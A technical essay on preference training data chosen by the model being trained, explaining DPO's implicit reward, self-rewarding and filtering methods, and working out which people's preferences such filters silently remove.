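# Preference data chosen by the model being trained: which values it leaves out, and how to detect and correct the loss

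## How a model comes to choose its own preference data

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of this later training relies on records of what somebody preferred. One such record is a preference pair, which contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the preferred response. A training run may use thousands or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and each one shifts the model slightly towards the preferred response and away from the other.

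In the simplest arrangement, people read the responses and label them. This is slow and expensive, so laboratories have given more and more of the work to models, including the model being trained. That model may write the responses, choose the better one in each pair, select which pairs to keep, or set how much each pair counts. Preference pairs are self-selected data when any of these steps depends on the model being trained or a close copy of it. Preferences the model already fits badly may then drop out of the evidence about what people want, without anybody noticing.

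### What a preference pair records

Most preference training assumes a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), a number for how good it is, and the chance that response 1 beats response 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

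The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so labels can reveal only the differences between rewards.

People judge responses differently, but this formula uses a single function *r* for everyone. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of a group that mixes medical experts and untrained users. The experts ask about niche topics and are more likely to prefer detailed answers full of jargon. Even the same reader's preferences vary with the task, since the best summary is usually more concise than the best piece of creative writing. In their account, people respond to features of a text, such as its length, tone or correctness, and the same feature can attract one group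 and put off another.

That suggests defining a value as a stable tendency of some people, or of people in some situation, to prefer one feature of a response over another. The definition deliberately includes minor preferences, such as a physician's liking for technical terms, as well as weightier ones, such as a religious reader's wish that advice on end-of-life care take her tradition seriously. It is useful because we can look for a value by counting how often the response with a given feature wins among pairs that differ in that feature.

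The target population is the set of people and situations whose preferences the developer intends the training to represent, such as every adult who uses a product, in every language it supports. Annotators are at best a sample from this population. If the developer hasn't stated a target population, there is no fact about whether a value is missing, because nobody has said what the data should contain.

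### From labels to a loss

The older way to learn from preference pairs is to fit a separate reward model to the labels, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which replaces both steps by training the language model directly on the pairs.

The derivation starts from the goal of the older method: find the model that earns the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed starting point. Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that a model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, π_ref for the starting point (the reference model), and β for the strength of the penalty. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the reward:

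$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the awkward last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of rewards, it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, which anyone can compute from a model in training, π_θ, and its reference:

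$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In words, a response has a high implicit reward if the model has become much more likely to produce it than the reference was. The signed margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the labelled winner *y_w* minus that of the labelled loser *y_l*:

$$m_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

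The margin is positive when the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label, and negative when it reverses that order. The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(*m_θ*) over the training pairs, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce it.

Suppose a patient asks what a test result means, and one response is short and plain while the other is detailed and technical. Relative to the reference model, the log-probability of the short response has risen by 12 and that of the detailed response has fallen by 8. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the implicit rewards are 1.2 and −0.8. For the same two responses, the margin is +2 if the annotator preferred the short one and −2 if the annotator was a physician who preferred the detailed one.

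| Label | Signed margin | Model's probability for the label | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short response preferred | +2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Either label, when the model equals its reference | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Detailed response preferred | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The last column comes from the gradient, the direction in which a pair moves the parameters. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO scales each pair's update by σ(−*m_θ*), which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The physician's label therefore produces an update about seven times as large as the opposite label would. Because ordinary DPO gives the most weight to pairs that contradict the model, a procedure that deletes them removes the strongest corrections in the dataset.

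The margin in the middle row is zero for every pair at the start of DPO, because the model and its reference are identical. Margins become informative only once the model has diverged from the reference, or when someone scores the pairs with a model that has already been through preference training.

### Four points of entry

The model in training can affect its own data by writing the candidate responses, labelling them, filtering the pairs, or weighting them.

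The most common way a model shapes its own preference data is by writing the responses, which also seems the most harmless way. Rafailov and colleagues already describe sampling both responses from the reference model and asking people to choose between them. Newer pipelines sample new responses from the current model throughout training, a variant known as online DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from Switzerland, describes such a step. The team kept the prompts from an existing preference dataset and discarded its responses and labels. For each prompt, the current 8-billion-parameter model wrote 12 responses (the 70-billion-parameter model wrote eight). A separate judge model scored them for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the winner and loser. For the smaller model, training therefore used one of the 66 possible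 pairs for each prompt.

Training a model on its own responses can improve it more than training it on other models' responses. Starting from the same checkpoint, online DPO raised the smaller model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 80.2 to 86.1, while DPO on a fixed set of responses from other models left it at 80.0. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar recipe with four responses per prompt and an outside judge, so more than one team uses this approach.

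A label can record a preference for a feature only if the two responses differ in it. If all 12 answers to the patient's question are short, no annotator can register a preference for a detailed one. The judge's scoring criteria narrow the data further. The Apertus team averaged scores for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following in an earlier stage for the larger model, but kept only helpfulness in the online stage, partly because the four scores were highly correlated. Scores that are highly correlated across the whole dataset can still disagree sharply on a small share of prompts, and those prompts may be where some group's values show.

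In *Apertus 1.5*, the model being trained writes the responses and another model labels them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is the classic case of one model doing both. The team first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on a few thousand examples derived from human-written conversations and rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response out of five under a fixed instruction, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The team averaged three scorings of each response and paired the highest-scoring response, as the winner, with the lowest, as the loser, discarding the pair if their scores were equal. This yielded 3,964 pairs for one round of DPO and 6,942 for the next.

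The method worked by the usual measures. Over the two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings on held-out pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, so its labels were far from random. But the model still ordered nearly one pair in five differently from the human annotators, and an overall agreement rate doesn't show whether those disagreements are spread evenly or concentrated on one kind of person or request. Average response length also more than doubled, which may be a sign of systematic bias. Yuan and colleagues note the known link between length and estimated quality, and call their results preliminary.

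A scoring instruction isn't even necessary. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, start from a model that has already been through DPO and use its implicit reward as the judge. Their method, DICE, works as follows:

1. The current model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward ranks them, after a deduction for length. Without that deduction the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers; with it the difference fell to 21.
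3. The top response becomes the winner and the bottom one the loser.
4. The team mixes these pairs with pairs from the original preference dataset, runs DPO, and repeats the cycle with the updated model.

Two rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, from 12.7% to 20.7% for one model and from 18.2% to 27.6% for another. On 500 sampled pairs the implicit reward agreed with labels from GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, against 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. (The yardstick there is another language model, so this says little directly about people.)

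In DICE, the winner of a new pair is by definition the response with the higher implicit reward. The pair's signed margin, computed with the model that labelled it, therefore cannot be negative, so no new pair can contradict that model. The only exception comes from the length deduction, which lets a shorter response win with a lower raw reward. Any other contradiction has to come from the older pairs. In the experiments on the first of the two models, an even mix of old and new pairs did best, and Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained only on its own data "may keep reinforcing its current belief". A later theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), goes further and analyses the case where the reward for a response is the log-probability that the current model assigns to it.

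Self-labelling is also used in frontier training outside DPO. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also serves as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to check automatically, scoring responses against written rubrics and needing only a minimal set of human annotations. Moonshot described a similar mechanism for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. Both use reinforcement learning, with scores instead of preference pairs, but the training signal still depends on the model's own judgments. Other developers deliberately separate the models that write answers from the model that judges them. The pipeline in *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of frontier models, excludes models in the judge's family from writing candidate answers for the pool, to guard against judges favouring answers from their own family. The model being trained can still supply the losing response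 if its answer ranks third or lower in the pool.

Filtering happens after labelling, so it can discard judgements that people made. The signed margin is a convenient way to filter. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank pairs by this margin, keep roughly the lowest tenth, and describe negative values as undesirable "preference inversion". They usually compute it with a different model from the one they train, so their data is self-selected only when the two models are the same or nearly the same.

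The last point of entry is weighting. An extra weight that multiplies a pair's loss has the same effect as changing the number of copies of that pair, so the data become self-selected if that weight depends on the model. Ordinary DPO already weights each pair's gradient by σ(−*m_θ*), but this factor is just the slope of the loss. It doesn't make the data self-selected, because it affects how training reaches the best fit, while the best fit still reflects how often each kind of label occurs in the data.

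The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a softer form of weighting. The current model writes the responses, a reward model estimates the probability that one beats the other, and that probability weights the two possible labels in the loss. With the standard form of such a loss, when the margin between the responses is zero, a pair rated at 55% produces a gradient one tenth as large as a pair rated at 100%. This is sensible if 55% reflects the reward model's uncertainty about a question with one right answer. If it reflects a population split 55 to 45, the small gradient is still correct for the population as a whole, but the information about who preferred which response is lost.

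### Why the loss is silent

None of these interventions triggers a warning during training, because the loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset. A removed pair contributes no term and no gradient, just like a pair that never existed. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes DPO as maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. The paper also writes the trained model as a function of the sampling design, the rule that determines which comparisons enter the data, so the same loss leads to a different model when the design changes.

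The training loss can improve even as values disappear from the data. In a simplified example, 1,000 labels compare short and detailed medical answers, with 700 favouring short and 300 favouring detailed, and nothing else distinguishes the pairs. The best-fitting margin in favour of short answers is log(700/300), about 0.85, and the average loss is 0.61. If a filter drops 200 of the 300 labels for detail, the best-fitting margin rises to log(700/100), about 1.95, and the loss falls to 0.38. If the filter drops all 300, there is no finite best margin, so training can keep increasing the margin and the loss will keep falling towards zero.

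These numbers are calculated for an idealised case, and they would be less exact for a real model, which shares parameters across many kinds of prompt. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because an engineer watching the loss curve would think the filtered run was better. Held-out data doesn't reveal the problem if it has been through the same filter. The validation loss also falls to 0.38 when the validation set has the same 7-to-1 split.

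## Writing the filter down as a selection rule

Neither the loss nor a filtered validation set reveals what a filter removed, so anyone who wants to know has to start from the filter itself. Technical reports tend to describe filters in a sentence or two, such as "we kept the 70% of pairs with the clearest preference". A selection rule restates that sentence as a function. Its inputs are the prompt, the two responses, the label and the current model, and its output is the retention probability, the chance that the pair survives:

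$$q(x, y_w, y_l; \theta) = P(\text{the pair survives} \mid x, y_w, y_l, \theta)$$

Most published filters are hard cuts, so *q* is 1 for some pairs and 0 for the rest. For example, a rule that keeps every pair whose signed margin reaches a threshold *c* is

$$q = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_\theta \ge c \\ 0 & \text{if } m_\theta < c \end{cases}$$

Writing the function down requires four facts about the pipeline: what number the filter computes for each pair, which model computes it, where the cutoff is, and what happens to pairs that fail it. Some pipelines lower a failing pair's weight or reverse its label instead of deleting it. A weight that multiplies the loss can be used as *q*, because a pair with weight 0.3 contributes as much on average as a pair the filter keeps 30% of the time.

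When the cutoff is a percentile, as it often is, whether a pair is kept depends on the rest of the dataset. If a team adds 10,000 easy pairs and still keeps the top 70%, some harder pairs that used to pass will now fail. In a pipeline with several stages, a pair's overall retention probability is the product of its probabilities of passing each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones.

Swapping the winner and the loser and computing *q* again shows whether the rule depends on the label. In the earlier medical example, the margin was +2 for a reader who preferred the short answer and −2 for the physician. A rule that keeps only positive margins would keep the first reader's pair and delete the physician's, although the texts and the model are the same. A rule that deletes every pair with a margin above +1 or below −1 would delete both.

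### Keeping the pairs the model already fits

Selective DPO is a clear example of a filter that keeps the easy pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model and that training on them makes it worse. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves. Run ordinary DPO on each half, starting both times from the same fine-tuned model that the final run will use.
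2. Do this three times with different splits, which gives six models. The paper calls them reference models, but they have a different job from the reference model in the DPO formula: they only score pairs.
3. Score each pair with the three models that didn't train on it. The score is the pair's DPO loss, averaged over the three.
4. Rank the pairs by this score, keep the easiest, and run DPO on them in order from easy to hard.

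For UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs with labels derived from GPT-4's ratings, the team kept the easiest half. Writing *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ for the margins under the three scoring models, the rule is

$$q = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} -\log\sigma(m_k) \;\le\; \text{the median over all pairs}$$

and 0 otherwise. The loss falls as the margin rises, so "lowest validation loss" is close to being another name for "highest signed margin". Suppose that a single scoring model agrees with 70% of the labels. The half it discards then contains all of the 30% it contradicts, plus another 20% that it agrees with only weakly. Averaging over three models blurs this slightly. Margins of +2, +2 and −4 average to zero, but their mean loss is 1.42, against 0.69 for three margins of exactly zero, so a pair that splits the scoring models counts as harder than one on which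 all three are indifferent.

Gao and colleagues report a large improvement on AlpacaEval 2, of 9–16 percentage points. The win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. After the benchmark's adjustment for length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points. The paper acknowledges that the method tends to favour longer responses. The choice of cut is also somewhat circular, because the team settled on 50% after seeing how models trained on different shares of the data performed on the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, though with a different judge from the one used for the main results.

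Because the six scoring models start from the same checkpoint as the final model, the surviving pairs are self-selected data in this report's sense. Using scoring models so similar to the final model seems to help the benchmark score. When the team used 3-billion-parameter models to order the examples for a 7-billion-parameter model, the result was slightly worse than with the larger model's own ranking. Four models, each run ten times with different subsets and random seeds, learned held-out pairs in much the same order, so changing the seed would probably restore few of the discarded pairs.

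*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar cut repeatedly during training. In the first of three rounds, the model trains on the whole dataset. At the start of each later round, the method uses the latest model to compute the implicit reward margin of every original pair and keeps the 70% with the largest margins. The model also builds new pairs from its own responses, ranked by implicit reward as in DICE, and adds those with the largest margins until the dataset is back to its original size. In the third round, the score mixes 70% of the latest model's reward with 30% of the previous round's, to limit the influence of any one model's quirks.

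SeRA rescores the full original dataset each round, so a pair dropped in the second round can return in the third. It also differs from Selective DPO in scoring pairs the model has already trained on. A model that has partly memorised an unusual label may give that pair a positive margin, which would let it pass the filter.

SeRA's benefit depends on the size of the model. With Claude 3 as the judge, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama trained with SeRA beat its starting point on 74.2% of Alpaca questions, compared with 64.5% for DPO repeated over several rounds without the filter. For Mistral-7B, SeRA's standard recipe scored 86.9%, slightly below the 89.0% for repeated DPO, while a variant with far more self-written pairs reached 92.7%. Without any self-written pairs, the filter had a modest effect, raising TinyLlama's score from 63.0 to 65.4 on a dataset of human-labelled dialogues and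 from 59.6 to 61.0 on one of summaries.

Ko and colleagues recommend their margin cut partly as a way to reduce length bias. In their tests, the rewards of a model trained on high-margin pairs correlated less with response length than those of models trained with other selection methods. But Gao and colleagues reported a bias towards longer responses with a very similar rule, so the formula for a margin cut isn't enough to predict its side effects.

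### Bringing in an outside score

A margin from the model in training can be wrong, so some teams combine it with a second opinion. The method in *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses two margins. One is the implicit reward margin from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs, and the other comes from a separate reward model. The method clips each margin to a fixed range and rescales it to a number between 0 and 1, which it treats as the probability that the label is right. It then combines the two probabilities:

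$$P = \frac{p_{\text{im}}\, p_{\text{ex}}}{p_{\text{im}}\, p_{\text{ex}} + (1-p_{\text{im}})(1-p_{\text{ex}})}$$

If both sources give 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is 0.5. If either gives 0 and the other is below 1, the result is 0, so a single source can rule out a pair. The rule keeps the top 10%, so in practice a pair needs strong support for its label from both sources. This is hard to meet because the two kinds of margin were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback.

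The paper reports gains of 3 to 8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 over training on the full dataset. For the base version of Llama-3-8B, 6,000 selected pairs gave a win rate of 19.1%, against 15.3% for all of UltraFeedback and 11.0% for 6,000 random pairs. Individual results vary more widely, with a length-adjusted gain of 8.0 points for Mistral-7B but only 0.2 for the largest Qwen model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama scored the pairs, and most of the trained models were larger or came from another family. The data therefore count as self-selected mainly in the experiments that trained that same Llama.

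Deng and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps pairs whose two responses score almost equally on a measure of how closely they relate to the prompt. This rule passes the swap test, since reversing the label doesn't change how close the two scores are. On UltraFeedback, it did little better than random selection for base Llama-3-8B (11.4% against 11.0%) but clearly better for the instruction-tuned version (28.0% against 24.6%). A filter that ignores the label's direction can therefore be useful, although the implicit margin alone did better for both models.

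Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, leave the trained model out of the selection altogether. They pooled five public preference datasets and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rate the quality and difficulty of each prompt, while a separate reward model scored both responses. A pair survived the first version of the filter if it met all of these conditions:

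- The prompt was of good or excellent quality, and harder than "very easy".
- The reward model scored the labelled winner above the labelled loser.
- The winner's score was above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th for a dataset made up entirely of code.

The conditions on the prompt pass the swap test, but the requirement that the winner outscore the loser fails it. In four of the five datasets, the reward model scored the labeled winner higher in only 70–80% of pairs, so this requirement alone removes 20–30% of them.

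The first version also shifted the mix of topics. Information-seeking prompts made up 48.6% of the largest source dataset by one of the paper's counts (38% by another) but 28.5% of the filtered mixture, and scores for instruction following slipped. The team noticed this because it had tagged every prompt by task. It added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs for which it relaxed the quality requirement. The final mixture, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the best single source dataset. It raised the average over 14 benchmarks from 54.0 to 56.0 for a Llama model and from 59.6 to 62.1 for a Qwen model. These gains combine the effects of filtering and of drawing on five datasets instead of one.

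Selection can also happen before any label exists. Pipelines usually pair the model's highest-scoring response with its lowest, as *Apertus 1.5* does. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this stops working well as the number of responses grows. They got the best results with a winner two standard deviations above the prompt's mean reward and a loser two below it. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, this gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than the usual pairing. Pairing the same winner with a response one standard deviation above the mean gave only 34.6%. The swap test can't be used in such a pipeline because the reward model's ranking is the label, so a pair with the opposite label has a retention probability of zero.

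### Keeping the pairs the model fits worst

The filter from Qi and colleagues does the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward margins. They reason that DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−*m*), so among pairs that the scoring model ranks correctly, those with margins near zero have the largest weight and contribute the most to learning.

The rule doesn't quite match this argument. Negative margins get even larger weights, and the paper ranks pairs by the signed margin, not by its distance from zero, so the rule first keeps the pairs whose labels the scoring model contradicts most strongly. If that model disagrees with the labels as often as the reward model Djuhera and colleagues used, all the pairs it keeps from UltraFeedback are contradictions and none are the borderline cases the argument describes.

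The team scored the pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained with several rounds of DPO, then trained another model, from the Llama 3.1 family, on the selected pairs. On UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 16.8% with the full dataset to 19.5% with the selected tenth, although the length-adjusted rate didn't change. On the other three datasets, the win rate rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

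### Weighting instead of deleting

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October 2026, replace the cut with a sliding scale. Each pair has a reliability weight *w* between 0 and 1, which stands for the chance that the label reports the true preference and not its opposite. If *p* is the model's probability for the label, the probability of observing that label becomes

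$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

With *w* = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With *w* = ½ the expression equals ½ whatever the model predicts, so the pair has no influence. Below ½ the pair pushes the model away from the labelled winner, and *w* = 0 fully reverses the label.

The algorithm begins with an ordinary DPO run and sets every weight to 1. It divides each signed margin by a robust measure of the spread of all the margins, which gives a standardised margin *z*. A pair keeps its full weight if the model agrees with the label or contradicts it by less than a cut *c*. For stronger contradictions, the paper's update formula simplifies on the first pass to

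$$w = \frac{1 - e^{-c}}{1 - e^{-|z|}} \qquad \text{when } z < -c$$

The algorithm then trains the model with the new weights, recomputes the margins and repeats. A penalty keeps the weights near 1, but it weakens as a weight falls, so under some settings the weight of a strongly contradicted pair can fall to zero over several passes.

For the language-model experiments, the team set *c* to 0.85. The first-pass weight is then 0.91 at *z* = −1, 0.66 at *z* = −2, and never below 0.57. The weights stay above ½ under these settings, so the method reduced the influence of suspect labels without reversing any.

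Even so, a weight of 0.66 is a heavy penalty, because a weight of ½ already means no influence. The physician's pair, for example, has a margin of −2. If the spread of the margins is 1, the weight of its update falls from 0.88 under ordinary DPO to 0.09 under the reliability model, which is less than the 0.12 for the opposite label. Because the pair is still in the dataset, a count of surviving pairs would show no loss.

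The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and used a reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. With no labels altered, the weighted version won 52.8% of the comparisons. With 30% of the labels reversed at random, it won 55.1%, while ordinary DPO on the same data won 34.5%. Another method, which partly reverses labels, did equally well. The paper also proves a limit on how reliably any method can identify a reversed label from a single annotation.

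### Dropping weakly held preferences

Developers filtered preference data before these methods existed, and in an early version the score came from people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used comparisons from crowdworkers, who talked with Anthropic's models, chose between two responses at each turn, and rated how strongly they preferred their choice. The team included a comparison only if the worker "expressed a preference stronger than the weakest available", according to the passage quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' documentation. The team left out ties and weighted the remaining comparisons equally.

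This rule keeps a comparison only if the annotator strongly prefers one of the responses, regardless of which response wins or what the model is. It still favors a group of people who feel strongly about a feature over a group who feel only mildly about it. Bai and colleagues report that their training as a whole improved performance on almost all language evaluations, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

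OpenAI's early InstructGPT work had a related rule. Labellers were encouraged to mark two responses as tied when their quality was similar, but the reward model wasn't trained on the tied pairs. For more recent commercial models, it is often impossible to write the rule down. Chalkidis surveyed six families of models and found that developers document their use of preference data fairly well but say little about how they filter it.

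### The rules side by side

| Source | Score | What the rule keeps | Does swapping the label matter? | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | DPO loss under close copies of the trained model | Lowest 50% | Yes | 9.8 and 16.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Ko and colleagues | Implicit margin under the current model | Highest 70%, plus self-written pairs | Yes | 9.7 points over repeated DPO for a 1.1B model, −2.1 for a 7B model |
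| Deng and colleagues | Implicit margin and outside reward margin combined | Highest 10% | Yes | 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Outside reward margin, winner's reward, prompt ratings | Pairs that pass every cut, plus additions for some tasks | Yes | 2.1 and 2.5 points on an average of 14 benchmarks |
| Xiao and colleagues | Outside reward for each response | Winner and loser two standard deviations either side of the mean | No independent label | About 3 points over highest against lowest |
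| Qi and colleagues | Implicit margin, usually from another model | Lowest 10% | Yes | 0.2 to 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Luo and colleagues | Standardised margin under the current model | All pairs, with less weight on those the model clearly contradicts | Yes | 2.8 points over DPO on unaltered labels |
| Bai and colleagues | Annotator's stated strength of preference | All but ties and the weakest preferences | No | Given only for the training as a whole |

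The gains in the last column come from different models, judges and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The third column is more puzzling, because Deng and colleagues keep the tenth of UltraFeedback with the highest margins, Qi and colleagues keep the tenth with the lowest, and both report better results than with the full dataset.

Both papers also report tests of something like the opposing rule, which did badly. When Deng and colleagues trained on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins, the win rate was 37.0%, compared with 82.9% for 2,000 random pairs. Selective DPO, one of Qi and colleagues' baselines, scored 15.7% on UltraFeedback, compared with 17.5% for random selection. But Qi and colleagues limited every method to 10% of the data, and Gao and colleagues had warned that keeping too few of the easiest pairs also hurts.

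Part of the explanation may be that "lowest margin" means something different in each paper. One scoring model was small and had seen 2,000 preference pairs, while the other was larger and had been through several rounds of DPO. A pair at the bottom of one ranking could be in the middle of the other. Some of the gain over the full dataset also seems to require no selection rule. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, a random tenth of the data gave a higher win rate than the full set on three of the four datasets.

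These results are decent evidence that a model needs only a small part of a preference dataset to score well on a general chat benchmark. They don't show that the discarded pairs were worthless, because one team may have improved its score after discarding pairs that another team kept while also improving its score. AlpacaEval 2 averages over 805 prompts, so one point is about eight prompts. If only eight prompts involved something a particular group of users cared about, a filter could lose that preference completely and still raise the score by improving answers to ten others.

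The tests on UltraFeedback are even weaker evidence about people, since GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind the labels and a GPT-4 model judged the results in both papers. Only one of the four datasets that Qi and colleagues used, SHP, has human labels. Keeping the lowest tenth raised the win rate by 0.2 points on SHP, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 points on the three synthetic datasets.

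## Working out which preferences a rule removes

Before training starts, a team that has written its filter down as a selection rule can work out much of what the filter will delete. What it deletes depends on the type of rule and on what the scoring model already favours. The effect of the rule type is easier to work out because it mostly takes arithmetic.

### One divided question under several rules

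Take the medical question again, and call the short answer A and the detailed answer B. Of 10,000 labels, 7,000 favour A and 3,000 favour B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.8. A label for A then has a loss of 0.22 and a margin of +1.39, while a label for B has a loss of 1.61 and a margin of −1.39. (In real data the margins would vary from pair to pair.) Different rules leave very different datasets:

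| Rule | A labels kept | B labels kept | A's share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Keep losses of 1 or less | 7,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Keep each label with the probability the model gives it | 5,600 | 600 | 90% |
| Keep margins of 2 or more | 0 | 0 | No data |
| Keep margins between −1 and +1 | 0 | 0 | No data |
| Keep only negative margins | 0 | 3,000 | 0% |

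A cut at a loss of 1 keeps any label to which the model gives a probability of at least 37%. If the model gave A a probability of 0.6, the B labels would have a loss of 0.92 and the cut would remove nothing. At 0.8, the cut removes all 3,000 B labels, so every remaining label favors A.

The third rule looks fairer, since some B labels survive, but it still raises A's share from 70% to 90%. The odds show why:

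$$\frac{\text{A labels kept}}{\text{B labels kept}} = \frac{7{,}000}{3{,}000} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 9.3$$

The filter multiplies the population's odds by the model's odds, so the model's prediction counts as extra evidence on top of the labels. A more accurate model doesn't remove this effect. If the model gave A a probability of 0.7, matching the population, the filter would keep 4,900 labels for A and 900 for B, and A's share would still rise to 84%. Only a model that gave A and B equal probability would leave the split at 70 to 30.

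Two of the rules remove all evidence about the question from the training data. They don't favour either side, but the model's behaviour on that question then depends on its starting point and on what it learns from other prompts.

The table counts labels, but the effect on people can be much more uneven. Suppose one group supplied 2,500 of the 10,000 labels, and 2,000 of those favour B. The loss cut then deletes 80% of that group's labels and 13% of everyone else's.

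### Labels the model contradicts

Rules that drop high losses, or keep only high signed margins, first remove the preferences that the scoring model contradicts. Finding out whose preferences those are requires data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement. It checked how often two general-purpose reward models agreed with labels from seven countries, using PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked with language models and scored the responses.

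A filter that deletes every label its scoring model contradicts would remove whatever share the reward model got "wrong". Subtracting the reported accuracies from 100% gives these shares:

| Country | Deleted using the Tülu 3 reward model | Deleted using the OpenAssistant reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 48% | 48% |
| New Zealand | 38% | 43% |
| Israel | 37% | 37% |
| South Africa | 37% | 36% |
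| Chile | 36% | 45% |
| Australia | 34% | 40% |
| Canada | 31% | 40% |

With the Tülu 3 model, the rule would remove nearly half of the Mexican labels but less than a third of the Canadian ones. Changing the scoring model greatly changes the share removed for Chile and Canada but has almost no effect for Israel.

These figures are tentative because Oh and colleagues measured the agreement rates but didn't run this filter. They excluded the United States and Britain, whose views they treat as the majority, so there is no figure for the people the reward models probably fit best. All the conversations were in English. They included countries with as few as 21 respondents and tested on 15% of each country's users, so some of the percentages may reflect the tastes of only a few people. They explicitly don't claim that the contradicted labels capture authentic cultural values.

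Still, the contradicted labels don't seem to be only noise. The team trained country-specific reward models on the 58% of pairs whose labels the general model supported least, giving less weight to the strongest contradictions. These models averaged 63.7% accuracy on all of a country's test pairs, compared with 60.3% for models trained the same way on a random 58%. In the examples the team examined, the preferences that received more weight often concerned tone, style or depth of explanation, and rarely facts.

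### Near-ties and settled preferences

A rule that requires a large margin also removes pairs whose two responses the model scores almost equally. In some of these pairs, the responses are so similar that hardly anybody would care which one wins. In others, the responses differ in a way that matters a lot to some people, but the model hasn't learned to respond to the difference. This may be true of the pair from the religious reader with a question about end-of-life care. If earlier training contained few preferences like hers, the margin on her pair could be close to zero, and the filter couldn't distinguish it from a pair whose responses differ only by a comma. Large-margin rules are therefore likely to disproportionately remove preferences that reflect values new to the model, which are among the things preference training is supposed to teach.

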